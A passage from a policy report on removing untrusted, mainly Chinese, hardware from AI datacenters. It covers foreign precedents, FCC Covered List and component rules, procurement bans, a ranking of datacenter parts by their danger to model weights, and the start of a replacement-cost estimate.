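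The closest precedent for removing parts from AI datacenters is Chinese government guidance that Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources. The guidance reportedly required new datacenter projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case for projects further along. Reuters could not establish whether the guidance applied nationwide or only in some provinces.

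The guidance may have applied to much of the industry. Reuters found that Chinese AI datacenter projects had received over $100 billion in state funding since 2021, and that most of the country's datacenters had received some. It is unclear how many projects had to change their plans. Some stopped before construction, including one in a northwestern province that had planned to use Nvidia chips. Reuters did not name any site that had removed installed chips.

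The 30% threshold limits how much other governments can learn from this case. Operators usually install expensive chips late, once a building has power and cooling, so a site less than 30% complete probably has few or none. The guidance therefore probably worked as a ban on purchases for most of the affected projects. It also covered only AI chips, which are easy to find because they are a datacenter's main purchase. The case doesn't show whether operators could find small foreign parts in the networking or power equipment of a finished site.

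### How the removals compare

The table covers the removals in Britain, Germany and China, and the EU's proposal. The years run from the government's decision or agreement to the deadline, except for the EU's, which would run from the publication of the supplier list.

| Removal | Years allowed | Who pays | Share done | Main cause of slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, core | 3, later almost 4 | Operators | BT: over 99% of traffic by the deadline | Old 2G and 3G services |
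| Britain, all 5G | About 7.5 | Operators | No public figure | Not known |
| Germany, core | About 2.5 | Operators | Apparently almost all | None reported |
| Germany, management systems | About 5.5 | Operators | No public figure | None reported |
| EU, mobile networks (proposed) | Up to 3 | Operators | About 60 of 100 networks already clear | Governments want a more flexible deadline |
| China, state offices | 3, then new orders | State bodies | No public figure | Probably software |
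| China, state-funded AI datacenters | No public deadline | Not known | No public figure | Not known |

AI operators are more like BT and Deutsche Telekom, which pay for the work themselves, than like rural American carriers. BT's experience suggests AI operators would still have trouble with old systems that a few users or machines depend on. In a datacenter, these could be an aging storage network or a management tool that works with only one maker's hardware. Operators would do well to deal with these systems first, even though they contain few of the untrusted parts.

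Britain allowed more than seven years, so much of the removal could happen during ordinary upgrades. This benefit would only partly carry over to AI datacenters. AI operators replace servers and network equipment so often that even three years might be enough to do the same, but a three-year deadline would force them to discard much of their power and cooling equipment early. A seven-year deadline would be cheaper, but it would leave several generations of models exposed if the government's concern is the theft of model weights.

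Supply problems could be worse for datacenters than for mobile networks. The mobile industry fears shortages and higher prices even though European operators can turn to Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung, which already supply most of the EU's 5G networks. Datacenter buyers of optical transceivers would have to do without the Chinese firms that dominate that market.

China's 30% rule, which sorts sites by how far construction has progressed, is probably the easiest feature to copy. A government with such a rule can keep untrusted parts out of new buildings at little cost and take longer to replace those in sites already operating. In the United States, the rule would cover most of the future stock of datacenters, but it would not protect the models now running in finished buildings.

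## Deciding which suppliers and parts count as untrusted

Congress and the FCC had already named Huawei and ZTE as untrusted, so the US carriers did not have to decide which suppliers to distrust. Nobody has drawn up a similar list for AI datacenters. Anyone ordering or planning a removal there can judge a product by who made it, where it was made, or whose parts it contains. US rules now use all three tests, and a product can pass one but fail another.

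### The maker

The Covered List began in March 2021 with five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, and the camera and radio makers Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Judging equipment by its maker takes little technical work. A listed company can't avoid the list by moving a factory abroad or selling through a subsidiary, because the list covers the company and its subsidiaries and affiliates wherever they manufacture.

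Rebranding is harder to deal with. In February 2024, security researchers disclosed that hackers could watch video from doorbell cameras made by Eken, a foreign company. According to the FCC's *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), within weeks a company named Converge Beauty had obtained new FCC identification numbers for electrically identical cameras, with a filing signed by Eken employees. Eken is not on the Covered List, but a listed company could try the same thing.

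It can also be unclear who the maker is. The FCC counts any company with substantial responsibility for a major stage of production, such as design, manufacture or assembly, so one product can have several makers. Two companies that make communications modules want the FCC to be more specific. Eagle Electronics would exempt a product whose original design is foreign if an American company now controls the design and the firmware updates. Telit Cinterion would count as a maker anyone who signs the firmware, runs the update system or holds the cryptographic keys. Both proposals depend heavily on who controls the firmware, which seems right for a datacenter, where an update could invalidate an earlier inspection.

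### The place of production

The FCC began listing whole classes of foreign-made products in December 2025, starting with drones and their critical parts. It added consumer routers in March 2026 and power inverters and mobile robots in July. National security agencies had warned that the robots and inverters could enable surveillance or remote manipulation and create supply chain weaknesses, according to Nextgov's *FCC blocks approval of new foreign-made robots, power inverters* (2026).

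A test by place of production works even when the regulator knows nothing about a factory's owner. But these rules apply to every foreign country, so they also cover products from allies and from American companies' own factories abroad. They can also let risky parts through. An inverter counts as domestic if its maker assembles it in the United States and domestic components make up more than 65% of the total component cost, or 75% from 2029. The control chip, which matters most for security, may be a small share of that cost, so it can be foreign even in an inverter that counts as domestic.

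So far these classes include very little of what is in an AI datacenter. The router listing applies only to consumer-grade models. In August 2026 the FCC (2026) narrowed the inverter listing to models that can run in parallel with the public grid and that have, or can accept, a remote connection. The Pentagon had advised that other inverters could cause only local problems, which their owners could generally manage. The narrower listing is reasonable for protecting the grid, but for an AI company a local problem could mean losing power to an entire training site. An operator that relied on the FCC's definition could therefore trust a foreign backup inverter capable of causing such an outage.

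Regulators may also struggle to check where a product comes from. In July 2026 the FCC accused a drone company, Odyssey Robot, of falsely claiming to manufacture in the United States. The FCC found out only because Odyssey had named an American assembler, which no rule required, and the assembler denied building the drones.

The FCC has proposed that a product is foreign if it "either" fails the domestic-content test "and" was designed or developed abroad, which leaves unclear whether a product must meet one condition or both. An American-designed switch assembled in Malaysia would be foreign if one condition is enough, but not if both are required.

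### Conditional approvals

A company whose product falls into one of these classes can apply for conditional approval, which exempts the product from the Covered List. The Pentagon decides applications for robots, and either the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security can decide the others. In spring 2026 the Pentagon approved certain drones from four companies and, for limited periods, certain routers from Netgear, Adtran, Amazon and eero.

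Applicants for approval must commit to a plan to move production to the United States, according to *Covered List Roundup* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The approvals are therefore partly industrial policy, since a promise to build an American factory does not make the products a company imports in the meantime any safer.

Datacenter operators also risk buying approved equipment that they later have to remove. Owners may use a device only while it is authorized, and the FCC has proposed a quick procedure for revoking a product's authorization once its conditional approval ends. The company would have ten days to respond.

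The FCC's rules forbid changes to covered equipment, which would have stopped firmware updates for drones, routers, inverters and robots that people already own. The FCC waived the rule for updates that protect users. For drones and routers, the waiver lasts until January 1, 2029. A removal order for datacenters would need a similar exemption, because operators might have to run untrusted equipment for years before replacing it, and the equipment would be more dangerous without security updates.

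### The parts inside

In October 2025 the FCC (2025) began to restrict hardware components as well as whole products. It stopped authorizing devices that contain a listed company's modular transmitter, a ready-made radio unit that manufacturers build into other products. In July 2026 it extended the ban to logic-bearing components in general.

The FCC's definition covers any physical part that uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 cycles per second, or that uses radio-frequency energy to process data. The threshold is the lowest frequency at which the FCC regulates interference, so it reflects the agency's legal powers more than any security judgment. Even a cheap microcontroller runs at millions of cycles per second, so almost every programmable chip exceeds the threshold. The definition excludes cables, housings, plain battery cells and bare motors. It probably covers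 battery management systems, motor controllers and baseboard management controllers.

The component rule took effect on October 13, 2026. It bars a device when all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone applies for a new FCC authorization for the device. Products with an earlier authorization can stay on sale, although their makers may not add a prohibited part to them. Applications pending on October 13 are also exempt unless the applicant later changes a logic-bearing component.
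2. The device contains a logic-bearing hardware component.
3. A company named on the Covered List, or its subsidiary or affiliate, produced that component. A company does not count just because it makes drones or routers abroad.
4. The FCC would have to refuse the device if the named company had made all of it.

The last condition narrows the rule. Huawei's listing is for telecommunications equipment, so a Huawei chip would keep a new telecom switch off the market. The FCC says it applies the rule only to communications equipment that needs its authorization. A chiller's control board with the same chip might therefore be allowed, even though it could be used to help shut down a datacenter.

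The FCC first used the rule on October 22, when it barred a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter. Both contained chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, which advertises built-in detection of human faces (Smalley, 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*). This was probably an easy case because HiSilicon is well known as a Huawei company. A minor controller from an obscure affiliate would be much harder to spot on a server board.

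The rule also leaves out software and firmware. A device can run firmware that Huawei wrote, as long as the chip comes from another company. The FCC said it had too little evidence to ban software and firmware too, and that such a ban would be hard to enforce, but it has asked for comments on one.

### The FCC's evidence and its cost estimate

CTIA wanted the FCC to restrict only parts that can redirect or see users' data. The FCC replied that other parts can do harm too. For example, a compromised encryption chip could lie dormant for years, and a faulty component could disrupt communications with power spikes. The same reasoning would apply to the power and cooling controls in an AI datacenter.

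The FCC's evidence supports the claim that compromised hardware is dangerous, but gives much weaker support to the claim that listed companies have compromised any. The FCC cites research on malicious circuits and flaws in real products, but two of those flaws were in Samsung's modem chips and Intel's management engine, and neither company is on the list. It also cites AcidRain, malware that erased modems in Europe in 2022. The attackers delivered it over a network, so the attack shows what someone can do with control of a device, whoever made it. The argument for avoiding listed companies' chips therefore still rests on who could control those companies. That may be a good enough reason, but operators will also need to defend against flaws in the parts they trust.

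Other trade groups complained that the term "logic-bearing" was vague, and that nobody could trace the origin of so many parts. The FCC answered the first complaint by defining the term. It answered the second by noting that federal guidance already recommends a hardware bill of materials, a list of the components in a product and where they come from. It now proposes to require one with every application for certification. The FCC guesses that about half of the equipment needing authorization already meets the proposed requirements for hardware and software lists.

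The FCC estimates that its July decision will cost at most $300 million in one-time spending and $40 million a year. The one-time cost is for changing the systems of up to 1,500 online marketplaces, which must start to display FCC identification numbers. The annual cost is for sellers' time to add those numbers to their listings. Neither figure includes the cost of replacing components.

For components, the FCC says only that listed companies have a small share of the US market and that few manufacturers will therefore have to redesign anything. It cites a web page on the leading makers of optical transceivers, none of which was on the Covered List, and a ranking of the countries that export chips to the United States. The ranking is weak evidence because it presumably leaves out chips that arrive inside finished machines. The conclusion may be right for the companies now on the list, but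 it would not hold if the government added a major transceiver maker, so these figures are not a sound basis for estimating the cost of a wider ban.

The FCC also considered banning every component from listed companies, including screws. It rejected this because manufacturers would have to trace thousands of inputs and redesign many products, which could cause shortages. Yet in the same document it proposed that ban and asked for comments, with replies due by September 28, according to the FCC's *Order* (2026). Companies choosing suppliers now cannot be sure that the current definition will last.

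### Procurement bans and the Pentagon's list

The government has separate rules for its own purchases, and these can apply to equipment that is already installed. Section 889 of the 2019 defense act names the five companies first placed on the Covered List. Since August 2019, federal agencies have been barred from buying equipment or services that depend on those companies' telecom or surveillance products. Since August 2020, they have also been barred from contracting with any company that uses such products as a substantial or essential part of its systems, even if it uses them only for non-government work. Equipment that cannot redirect or read users' data is exempt.

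An AI company that wants federal contracts already has a reason to remove Huawei switches from its datacenters. Companies that do not sell to the government face no deadline, but many of the largest operators do sell to it.

Section 5949 of the 2023 defense act bars agencies, from December 23, 2027, from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers: SMIC, which makes processors and other chips for many designers, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The act does not require anyone to remove such chips from existing equipment. One commenter, Chris McGuire, urged the FCC to add all three companies to the Covered List. The FCC answered that it cannot add companies on its own initiative. But if Congress or a national security agency made the necessary finding about the three companies' communications equipment, the component rule would also apply to their chips.

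The Pentagon also keeps a list of companies that it considers part of China's military effort. In June 2026 it added Innolight, one of the world's leading makers of optical transceivers. Under a 2023 law, the Pentagon has been unable to sign contracts with listed companies since the end of June 2026, and from the end of June 2027 it must also stop buying their finished goods through other sellers. Private datacenters may still buy from Innolight, but the Pentagon is one of the agencies that can add companies to the Covered List, so Innolight's customers have good reason to prepare for it to be added.

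### One transceiver under six rules

A company whose Chinese owner is not on the Covered List might assemble an optical transceiver in Thailand around an American signal-processing chip.

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Covered List, named companies | Allowed | The owner is not on the list |
| Covered List, foreign-made classes | Allowed | Transceivers are not one of the classes |
| Component rule | Allowed | No listed company made the module or its main chip |
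| Section 889 | Allowed | The owner is not one of the five companies |
| Section 5949, from December 2027 | Uncertain | A smaller chip in the module could come from SMIC |
| Pentagon's list | Allowed, unless the owner is Innolight | The Pentagon may not buy from listed companies |

A private operator could buy this transceiver under all six rules. Simpler rules would give conflicting results. A ban on Chinese-owned makers would exclude it, but a ban on goods made in China would not. A ban on all foreign-made transceivers would exclude it along with an identical one from an American company's Thai factory. The officials drafting the ban on Chinese transceivers will have to decide which of these they mean.

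An American main chip is only partly reassuring, because a transceiver also has a small controller, and the company that makes the module usually writes the controller's firmware. If the worry is what Beijing could order a company to do, who owns the company matters more than where its factory is or where the main chip comes from.

The result could also change suddenly if the government put the owner on the Covered List, because its Thai subsidiary would then count as listed too. The FCC would stop authorizing new telecom equipment made by the company or containing its transceivers. Datacenters could keep the transceivers they already had, but they would then have millions of parts that the government had declared a risk.

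### How a wider scope multiplies the work

Suppose, for illustration, that a datacenter has 200 models of equipment, each with 50 logic-bearing components. Testing by maker means the operator has to check who makes each of the 200 models, while testing by contents means it has to trace 10,000 components to their producers and find out who owns each producer. A ban on every part from a distrusted country would add to that list the thousands of other inputs that worried the FCC.

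The FCC estimates that a hardware bill of materials takes up to $10,000 of work per product, so the lists for all 200 models would cost at most $2 million. Keeping them accurate is a bigger problem than the cost, because manufacturers sometimes switch chips between batches, and two servers of the same model can contain different parts. The FCC has proposed that companies report such changes within 30 days, but that would not help with machines bought years ago. When the operator finds a distrusted chip, it may have to replace the whole board, because few chips are practical to replace individually.

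Ownership is the least settled part of deciding which suppliers count as untrusted. The FCC publishes the names of some subsidiaries and affiliates of listed companies, but warns that the list is not comprehensive and that the agency may identify others later. In May 2026 the FCC (2026) ordered the development of a consolidated list of prohibited entities for screening applicants. In late October there was still no central list of the companies whose components trigger the ban, according to *Covered List Roundup*.

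A manufacturer that misses a listed company's subsidiary among its suppliers can have its application for a new product refused and need to redesign it. The same mistake would be worse in a removal from working datacenters, because an operator could replace thousands of parts, certify that no untrusted ones remained and then learn that a listed company owned the maker of another part. Two operators with identical equipment could also reach different conclusions if one investigated its suppliers' owners more thoroughly than the other.

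A government could avoid much of this by attaching a closed, dated list of companies, including their subsidiaries, to any removal order. It could ban new purchases from companies it identifies later, and let operators replace those companies' installed parts in the next refresh cycle unless the danger was urgent. Some distrusted parts would stay in place longer, but operators would know what they had to find.

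## Finding the parts in an AI datacenter and ranking their danger to model weights

A datacenter operator with a closed list of distrusted companies still has to find those companies' parts and decide which to replace first. The parts most dangerous to model weights are those that handle the weights unencrypted or control the machines that do. Most of these come from American, Taiwanese and South Korean companies. The parts that come mainly from Chinese companies, such as optical transceivers and batteries, are better suited to shutting down a datacenter than to stealing weights from it.

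### The parts, layer by layer

The table lists parts from the computers outward to the building. The last column shows what an attacker could do with AI data by controlling each part, if the operator had not encrypted the data.

| Part | What it does | Mostly made in | Access to AI data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Calculate with the weights | Taiwan, to American designs | Read, alter and send |
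| Memory | Holds weights and results during calculation | South Korea | Alter, but not send without help |
| Server circuit boards | Connect the chips | China and Taiwan | None, unless someone adds a chip |
| Baseboard management controllers | Let staff control servers remotely | Taiwan, often with American firmware | Read, alter and send on many servers |
| Network cards | Link servers to the network | Taiwan, to American and Israeli designs | Read, alter and send |
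| Switches | Direct traffic between servers | East and Southeast Asia, with American-designed chips | Read, alter and send |
| Optical transceivers | Turn electrical signals into light and back | China and Thailand | All fiber traffic passes through them |
| Storage drives | Keep saved copies of the weights | South Korea, Japan, China and Southeast Asia | Read and alter |
| Server power supplies | Convert current for each server | China and Thailand, often by Taiwanese firms | None directly |
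| Batteries and inverters | Keep the site running in an outage | China, with some inverters from Europe and the US | None |
| Transformers | Lower the voltage from the grid | Many countries, including the US, Mexico and South Korea | None |
| Cooling controls | Run pumps, fans and chillers | North America, Europe and China | None |
| Cameras | Watch rooms and entrances | China, Taiwan and South Korea | None, but they can film screens and keyboards |

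One part can have several origins. A typical management controller has a chip from the Taiwanese company ASPEED and firmware from the server's maker or the American company AMI. It sits on a board that may come from a Chinese factory, inside a server with an American brand name.

A bare circuit board has no logic to corrupt, but almost every signal in the server crosses it, so it is a good place to hide an extra chip.

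A server's power supply can share a management connection with its network cards, accelerators and management controller, according to *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a study presented at the Black Hat security conference. Nothing on that connection checks whether a part is genuine, so even a power supply, if compromised, might be able to attack the controller.

### Building the inventory

The operator's purchase records list the makers and models of its equipment. The operator can find out what is inside each model from bills of materials, supplier declarations, firmware scans and teardowns.

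A hardware bill of materials is the quickest way to find a listed company's chip, if the manufacturer has one and will share it. But it may not match a particular unit, because manufacturers sometimes switch chips between batches, and it may not name whoever wrote a chip's firmware.

The operator can ask its suppliers to declare in writing that their products contain nothing from a listed company. A declaration gives the operator someone to sue if it is false, but it can't cover parts the supplier doesn't know about. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from AI labs, goes further. It would have each AI company keep an inventory of all its suppliers, with their products and risk levels, and write contracts that pass security requirements down to subcontractors.

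Software can help count parts, because many of them report their maker, model and serial number to the server or switch. These reports don't prove where a part came from, because they come from the part's own memory or firmware. Some sellers of optical transceivers program them to report another company's brand so that that company's switches will accept them.

A firmware scan unpacks the code inside a part and compares it with known code. It can reveal that several brands use firmware from the same author. But a lot of firmware is hard to unpack. Moore collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, and only 168 of the 374 files in them unpacked into a complete file system.

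Technicians have to open a machine to see which chips it contains. They can read the markings on the chips, X-ray the boards and run electrical tests. Thiergart and colleagues recommend such inspections for critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards. A few teardowns will usually reveal an ordinary supplier's chip, because most units from the same batch contain it, but teardowns are a poor way to find sabotage. If someone had altered one server in a thousand, technicians would have to open about 3,000 randomly chosen servers for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. Even then, they could miss a change inside a chip.

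All of these methods work less well below the first tier of suppliers, the companies that sell directly to the operator. A server maker may buy boards from another company, which buys its chips from a distributor. The board maker has no contract with the datacenter operator and may treat its suppliers as a trade secret. Techstrong IT points out that parts can pass through distributors, subsidiaries and other suppliers, which makes their origin hard to establish. Many component makers outside China also use some Chinese components, according to *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (Schuman, 2026).

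An accurate inventory can also go out of date quickly. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes datacenters that rent space to several companies, where short-term contractors constantly swap servers. A contractor or a neighboring tenant could replace a basic component with an altered one. The altered part might carry a trusted maker's name, so a search for untrusted makers would miss it.

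The operator needs more certainty about the few kinds of part that can reach the weights than about the others. It could trace those few down to individual chips and firmware authors, and accept supplier declarations for most of the rest.

### How a compromised part could threaten the weights

To steal weights through hardware, an attacker needs access to them and a way to get them out of the building. Operators can encrypt weights in storage and on the network, but accelerators have to decrypt them to use them. Anything that can read an accelerator's memory at that moment can copy the weights.

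Some accelerators can shield their memory from the rest of the server, but Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in this protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The protection also depends on a secure area in the server's CPU, and chipmakers don't promise that it will withstand physical attacks.

Getting the weights out is hard because there are so many of them. The research organization RAND (2024) notes that models still work fairly well at four bits per weight, so a thief who wanted a model with a trillion weights would need to move about 500 gigabytes. A compromised part that leaked 100 bits a second through small changes in its power use would need almost 1,300 years to leak the whole model. RAND thinks a quarter of the model might be enough to be dangerous, but leaking that much would still take over 300 years.

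An encryption key is far smaller than the weights, so the same part could leak a 256-bit key in under three seconds. The attacker could then use the key to decrypt a copy of the weights taken from somewhere else. RAND considers this a more realistic use of such leaks than copying the weights directly. A part with a tiny outgoing channel can therefore still be dangerous if it can access keys or passwords.

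Other parts could help a thief without handling any AI data. A camera could film someone typing a password or show when a room is empty. RAND cites a case in which hackers got into hundreds of thousands of cameras made by the American company Verkada, and in some cases into its customers' internal networks.

Transformers, batteries, inverters and cooling controls can normally be used only to disrupt a datacenter, not to steal model weights. Someone who controlled them could cut the power or let the accelerators overheat, and might damage expensive equipment. China could have a reason to do this in a war over Taiwan. Lin (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, cites an American intelligence assessment that China can still set up hidden access to US infrastructure in advance and use it for disruptive attacks.

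Disruption can also make theft easier. RAND describes how an attacker might break an important service in the hope that staff hurrying to fix it would connect an outside device to an isolated network. Cooling equipment is harmless to data only if its network is separate. RAND cites the theft of 110 million customers' financial information from the retailer Target, in which the attackers got in through the heating and cooling. They used a contractor's stolen login, so they didn't need compromised cooling equipment.

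### RAND's five security levels

The same RAND report introduced five security levels for model weights. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it and adds stricter demands on suppliers.

1. Level 1 should stop amateurs. The company uses modern devices with built-in protections, but it has no special rules for hardware suppliers.
2. Level 2 should stop most professional hackers who make a moderate effort. The company's security team reviews every new supplier.
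3. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. The company buys servers and other devices only from suppliers that it has reviewed and found fairly secure, and avoids those accused of espionage.
4. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers. Someone must audit the source code of all hardware. RAND called network cards and accelerators a particularly large gap here.
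5. Level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The company builds its own hardware or buys from a very short list of suppliers that highly reliable experts, such as national security agencies, continuously vet.

An order to remove Chinese manufacturers' parts would help an operator meet the supplier rule at level 3. It would help much less with levels 4 and 5, which require evidence about the hardware itself, regardless of who made it. For example, an American network card would fail level 4 if no outsider had audited its firmware.

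RAND meant the levels as a guide, not a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought level 3 protections would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers.

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could reach level 5 yet. Thiergart and colleagues want AI labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. They plan for attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion, and want companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. They also warn that chip makers need years to build new security features into their designs. Nevo, RAND's lead author, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't get companies to level 5. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the scale from protecting weights to protecting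 the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which a thief can sometimes steal in a short conversation.

### Flaws in management controllers

The strongest evidence of danger concerns baseboard management controllers. Each controller has its own processor, memory and storage, and on some servers it can read and write part of the main memory without the operating system detecting it. According to Moore, researchers used one in 2019 to recover encryption keys from a locked server. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks does not clean an infected controller.

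Moore confirmed 123 findings about weaknesses in controllers and drafted 35 security advisories for products from eight vendors. AI models did much of the work, so attackers can presumably search for such flaws cheaply too. In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, Nvidia's researchers describe finding 18 flaws in controller firmware used in datacenters and building nine working attacks. In June 2026 a team at CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, found another flaw. An attacker with administrator privileges could have used it to permanently compromise a controller, according to Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure*.

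Attackers have already used flaws like these. Moore cites iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in 2021 in controllers made by the American company HPE. It faked firmware upgrades to stay in place and could wipe the server's disks on command. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added a controller flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities for the first time, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. The flaw was in AMI's firmware and let attackers bypass the login remotely. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the official US record of the flaw, gives a deadline of three weeks after the listing to apply a fix or stop using the product.

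Fixes don't always work. Supermicro needed more than a year and three rounds of patches to stop its controllers from accepting altered firmware as genuine, according to *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026). During that time, an operator that relied on the controller's own check could have installed malicious firmware without noticing.

AMI, HPE and Supermicro are all American companies, and these flaws look like mistakes. A removal order against Chinese makers would leave all of these controllers in place.

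### Evidence of deliberate tampering

There is much less public evidence that a Chinese manufacturer has sabotaged datacenter hardware. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to Supermicro server boards during manufacturing in China, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro firmly denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the denials, and an outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious chips. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published more in 2021, but nobody has shown one of the chips publicly. RAND's report refers to such attacks only as alleged.

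The attack that Bloomberg described is technically plausible, which is a reason to inspect boards. But Bloomberg's report is not good evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack, because outsiders have had no chip to examine.

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese solar inverters and batteries. Its two unnamed sources did not identify the makers or say how many devices the experts had found. The radios may have an innocent explanation, since manufacturers sometimes use one board for several products and leave unneeded parts on it. They would still worry a datacenter operator, because a cellular radio can bypass the site's network defenses.

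The same report said that in November 2024 someone in China remotely disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers. The incident is better evidence of the danger than the radios are, because the inverters did stop working. It also suggests that a supplier with ordinary remote access can cause an outage without hidden hardware.

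The security company Finite State audited Huawei firmware in 2019 and often found flaws that resembled backdoors, but found nothing similar in Western competitors' network equipment, according to CSIS's *China’s Weaponization of Global Cyber Supply Chains*. The audit supports the view that Huawei's equipment was easier to break into. It can't show whether the flaws were deliberate, because a careless programmer can leave the same flaw as a saboteur.

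The best-documented cases of state tampering with hardware involve the United States. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and used it to read dozens of countries' messages for decades. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how the National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to customers and added implants. These operations show that states will do what US officials fear from China, and that a good operation can go undiscovered for decades. The lack of public proof against Chinese makers is therefore only mildly reassuring.

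### Whether attackers need untrusted hardware

China's most damaging known intrusion into US communications did not depend on Chinese equipment. In late 2024, US officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine telecom companies. The hackers collected call records and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. In an August 2025 advisory, the United States and its allies said the hackers had been very successful at exploiting publicly known flaws, and gave examples in products from the American companies Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks.

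The largest US carriers had mostly avoided Huawei equipment, but hackers still breached their networks. A datacenter operator could likewise remove every Chinese part and still have its weights stolen through an unpatched American router. Patching is also much cheaper than replacing hardware, so it should come first.

Who made a part still matters, because a maker can hide access in the design or add it later through an update, while a hacker has to find a flaw in an American switch and use it before someone fixes it. Since 2021 China has also required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, which may be before customers have a fix. Removing Chinese parts takes these advantages away from Chinese state hackers. This probably helps most when an operator has already dealt with easier ways in.

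### The dispute over optical transceivers

The FCC plans to restrict optical transceivers next, but experts disagree about how dangerous they are.

Transceivers may be dangerous because everything that travels over fiber passes through them. Many also contain firmware, memory and a management interface. Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst whom Schuman interviewed, thinks this could let someone influence how a datacenter monitors and manages its traffic. She also worries about compromised updates and false diagnostic readings. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy expert at an advisory firm, said that transceivers definitely pose a risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* (2026). Neither is quoted explaining how a transceiver would get stolen weights out of the building.

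Aman Mahapatra, a technology consultant, told Schuman that a transceiver is a "comparatively dumb device" and that the near-term risk of espionage is small. He thinks security chiefs should worry more about their software suppliers and stolen logins. Encryption strengthens his case, because if the sender encrypts data before it reaches the transceiver, the transceiver handles only scrambled bits and never has the key.

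The size of the weights also helps the defender. An 800-gigabit-per-second transceiver could transmit a 500-gigabyte model in five seconds, but it couldn't store it. It would have to send the stolen data back along the same fiber, in a form that the switches accept and forward to the attacker. In a large cluster, each transceiver also carries only part of the traffic.

Which side of the dispute is right depends largely on whether the operator actually encrypts its internal traffic. Datacenters commonly encrypt data that leaves the building, but encryption is probably less common between the servers of a training cluster, where any delay can hold up thousands of chips. Thiergart and colleagues list encrypted links between accelerators as something companies need to demand from chip makers, so operators can't assume they have them.

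Where the encryption happens also matters. If the network card encrypts the data, the operator no longer has to trust the transceivers and switches but still has to trust the card. If the accelerator encrypts it, the card handles only encrypted data too.

Encryption cannot stop a transceiver from failing. If a manufacturer could cause thousands of its transceivers to fail at once, it could halt a training run, and the operator would need thousands of replacements. Sabotage is therefore a stronger reason than theft to replace Chinese transceivers, especially at a site that encrypts its internal links.

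### The ranking

The final table ranks parts by their danger to model weights, and then by their power to disrupt. It assumes that an attacker already controls the part, and that the operator encrypts stored weights and traffic between buildings but not traffic between servers.

Management controllers rank as the most dangerous parts, even though accelerators are closer to the weights. A controller can reach a server's memory and often has its own network connection, and attackers have exploited controllers before. An accelerator would need another part to send the weights out, and there is no public case of a maker sabotaging one.

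Chinese companies make few of the top three kinds of part. They make a much larger share of the circuit boards, transceivers, power supplies and batteries, so removing Chinese parts would reduce the risk of sabotage more than the risk of theft. An operator whose main concern is theft should first audit its management controllers and network cards, whoever made them.

| Rank | Part | Danger to weights | Power to disrupt | Main reason |
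|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseboard management controllers | Very high | High | Can reach server memory and often have their own network connection |
| 2 | Accelerators and their memory | Very high | High | Hold unencrypted weights but need another part to send them out |
| 3 | Network cards | High | High | Can often read server memory directly and send data |
| 4 | Server circuit boards | High | Medium | A hidden chip could intercept signals or attack the controller |
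| 5 | Switches | Medium | High | See unencrypted traffic and could hide a theft from monitoring |
| 6 | Optical transceivers | Low to medium | High | See unencrypted traffic but can't easily store or redirect it |
| 7 | Storage drives | Low | Medium | Hold the weights only in encrypted form |
| 8 | Server power supplies | Low | Medium | Handle no data but may connect to the controller |
| 9 | Cameras | Low | Very low | Could record passwords and guards' routines |
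| 10 | Cooling controls | Very low | High | Could overheat a whole hall |
| 11 | Batteries and inverters | Very low | High | Could fail during an outage or cause one |
| 12 | Transformers | Very low | Medium | Contain little logic but are slow to replace |

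## Estimating the cost of replacement

Replacing every optical transceiver at a site with 100,000 accelerators would cost about $520 million, with a range of $220 million to $1.6 billion. Replacing the switches, network cards and management controllers as well would raise the total to about $1.4 billion. If circuit boards and power equipment were also replaced, the total would be about $2.8 billion, or as much as the cost of a new site if the accelerators can't be removed from their boards. These totals are this report's own estimates, and several of the inputs are assumptions because operators and their suppliers publish few of the prices.

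### The formula

Cost = Σ n × (p + w) + L + T + D + A + P

- n is the number of parts of one type, p is the ordinary price of a replacement and w is the labor to install it. The sign Σ means doing this sum for every type of part and adding up the results.
- L is lost computing time: the number of idle accelerators, times the hours they are idle, times the value of an accelerator-hour.
- T is testing, D is disposal of the old parts, and A is administration, such as the inventory, contracts and records.
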